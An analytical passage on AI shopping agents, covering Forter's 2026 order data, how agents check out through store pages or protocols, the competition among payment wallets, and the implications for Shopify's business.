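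The best data on how agents pay comes from Forter, a fraud-prevention company that sees orders at many online merchants. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent completed itself. These orders were running at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, mostly because there were hardly any then. In the week of Black Friday, Muse placed 53% of the orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

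Agents placed 80% of these orders on the store's own pages, adding products to the cart and filling in the forms as a person would. The other 20% went through a protocol such as ACP or UCP, which lets the agent order directly through the store's system. In early September, 85% had gone through a protocol. Muse then arrived and used ordinary web pages. Orders through protocols still grew, perhaps fourfold over the autumn, because total orders rose 16-fold.

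So delegated purchases still go through the merchant's checkout, and if anything, agents are using it more. The software still has to calculate tax and check stock, and Shopify can collect its usual fee when an order goes through Shopify Payments. If the third claim is read this way, Shopify's case is as good as before.

The merchant's page loses much of its value when an agent does the shopping. When a parent buys a car seat there, the shop can show its safety reviews, suggest a seat protector and invite the parent to join a mailing list. An agent told to buy the narrow seat for under $300 may ignore all of that. The shopper also no longer benefits from a familiar page, because the agent is the one looking at it. The merchant still gets the order but loses some of the chances to sell more that made its own checkout worth defending.

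When people buy through an agent, they have to trust the agent and the wallet rather than the shop. PYMNTS argued in September that persuading people to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method would be harder than getting them to download Muse. Shopify wants Shop Pay to be the wallet, so that the agent never sees the card details and the order appears in the Shop app with the shopper's other orders. Stripe's Link and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet are similar. If shoppers choose one of those, Shopify may still process the payment, but another company will have the relationship with the buyer.

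The fee on sales could also return. Landymore reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees from agents' purchases to cover the cost of running Muse, which is free to use. If merchants end up paying those fees, they will face the kind of charge OpenAI abandoned in March.

Delegated purchasing may weaken Shopify's claims about data and cost more than its claim about the checkout. An agent that can use any website needs no special connection to the shop, so it can buy from a BigCommerce store as easily as from a Shopify one. Talk Commerce's *Will That New Agent Check Out or Be Blocked?* (2026) describes Menta, a free plugin that lets ChatGPT and Claude use the shopper's own card and accounts to buy from stores such as Amazon and Instacart without involving Shopify.

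Agents still have to find the right product before they can buy it, and Catalog may be the quickest way for them to find products from small shops. Shopify also allows agents, while Amazon tries to block them. That helps Shopify's merchants as long as the largest shops keep blocking agents, but Amazon could change its policy once agents bring enough customers to make it worthwhile.
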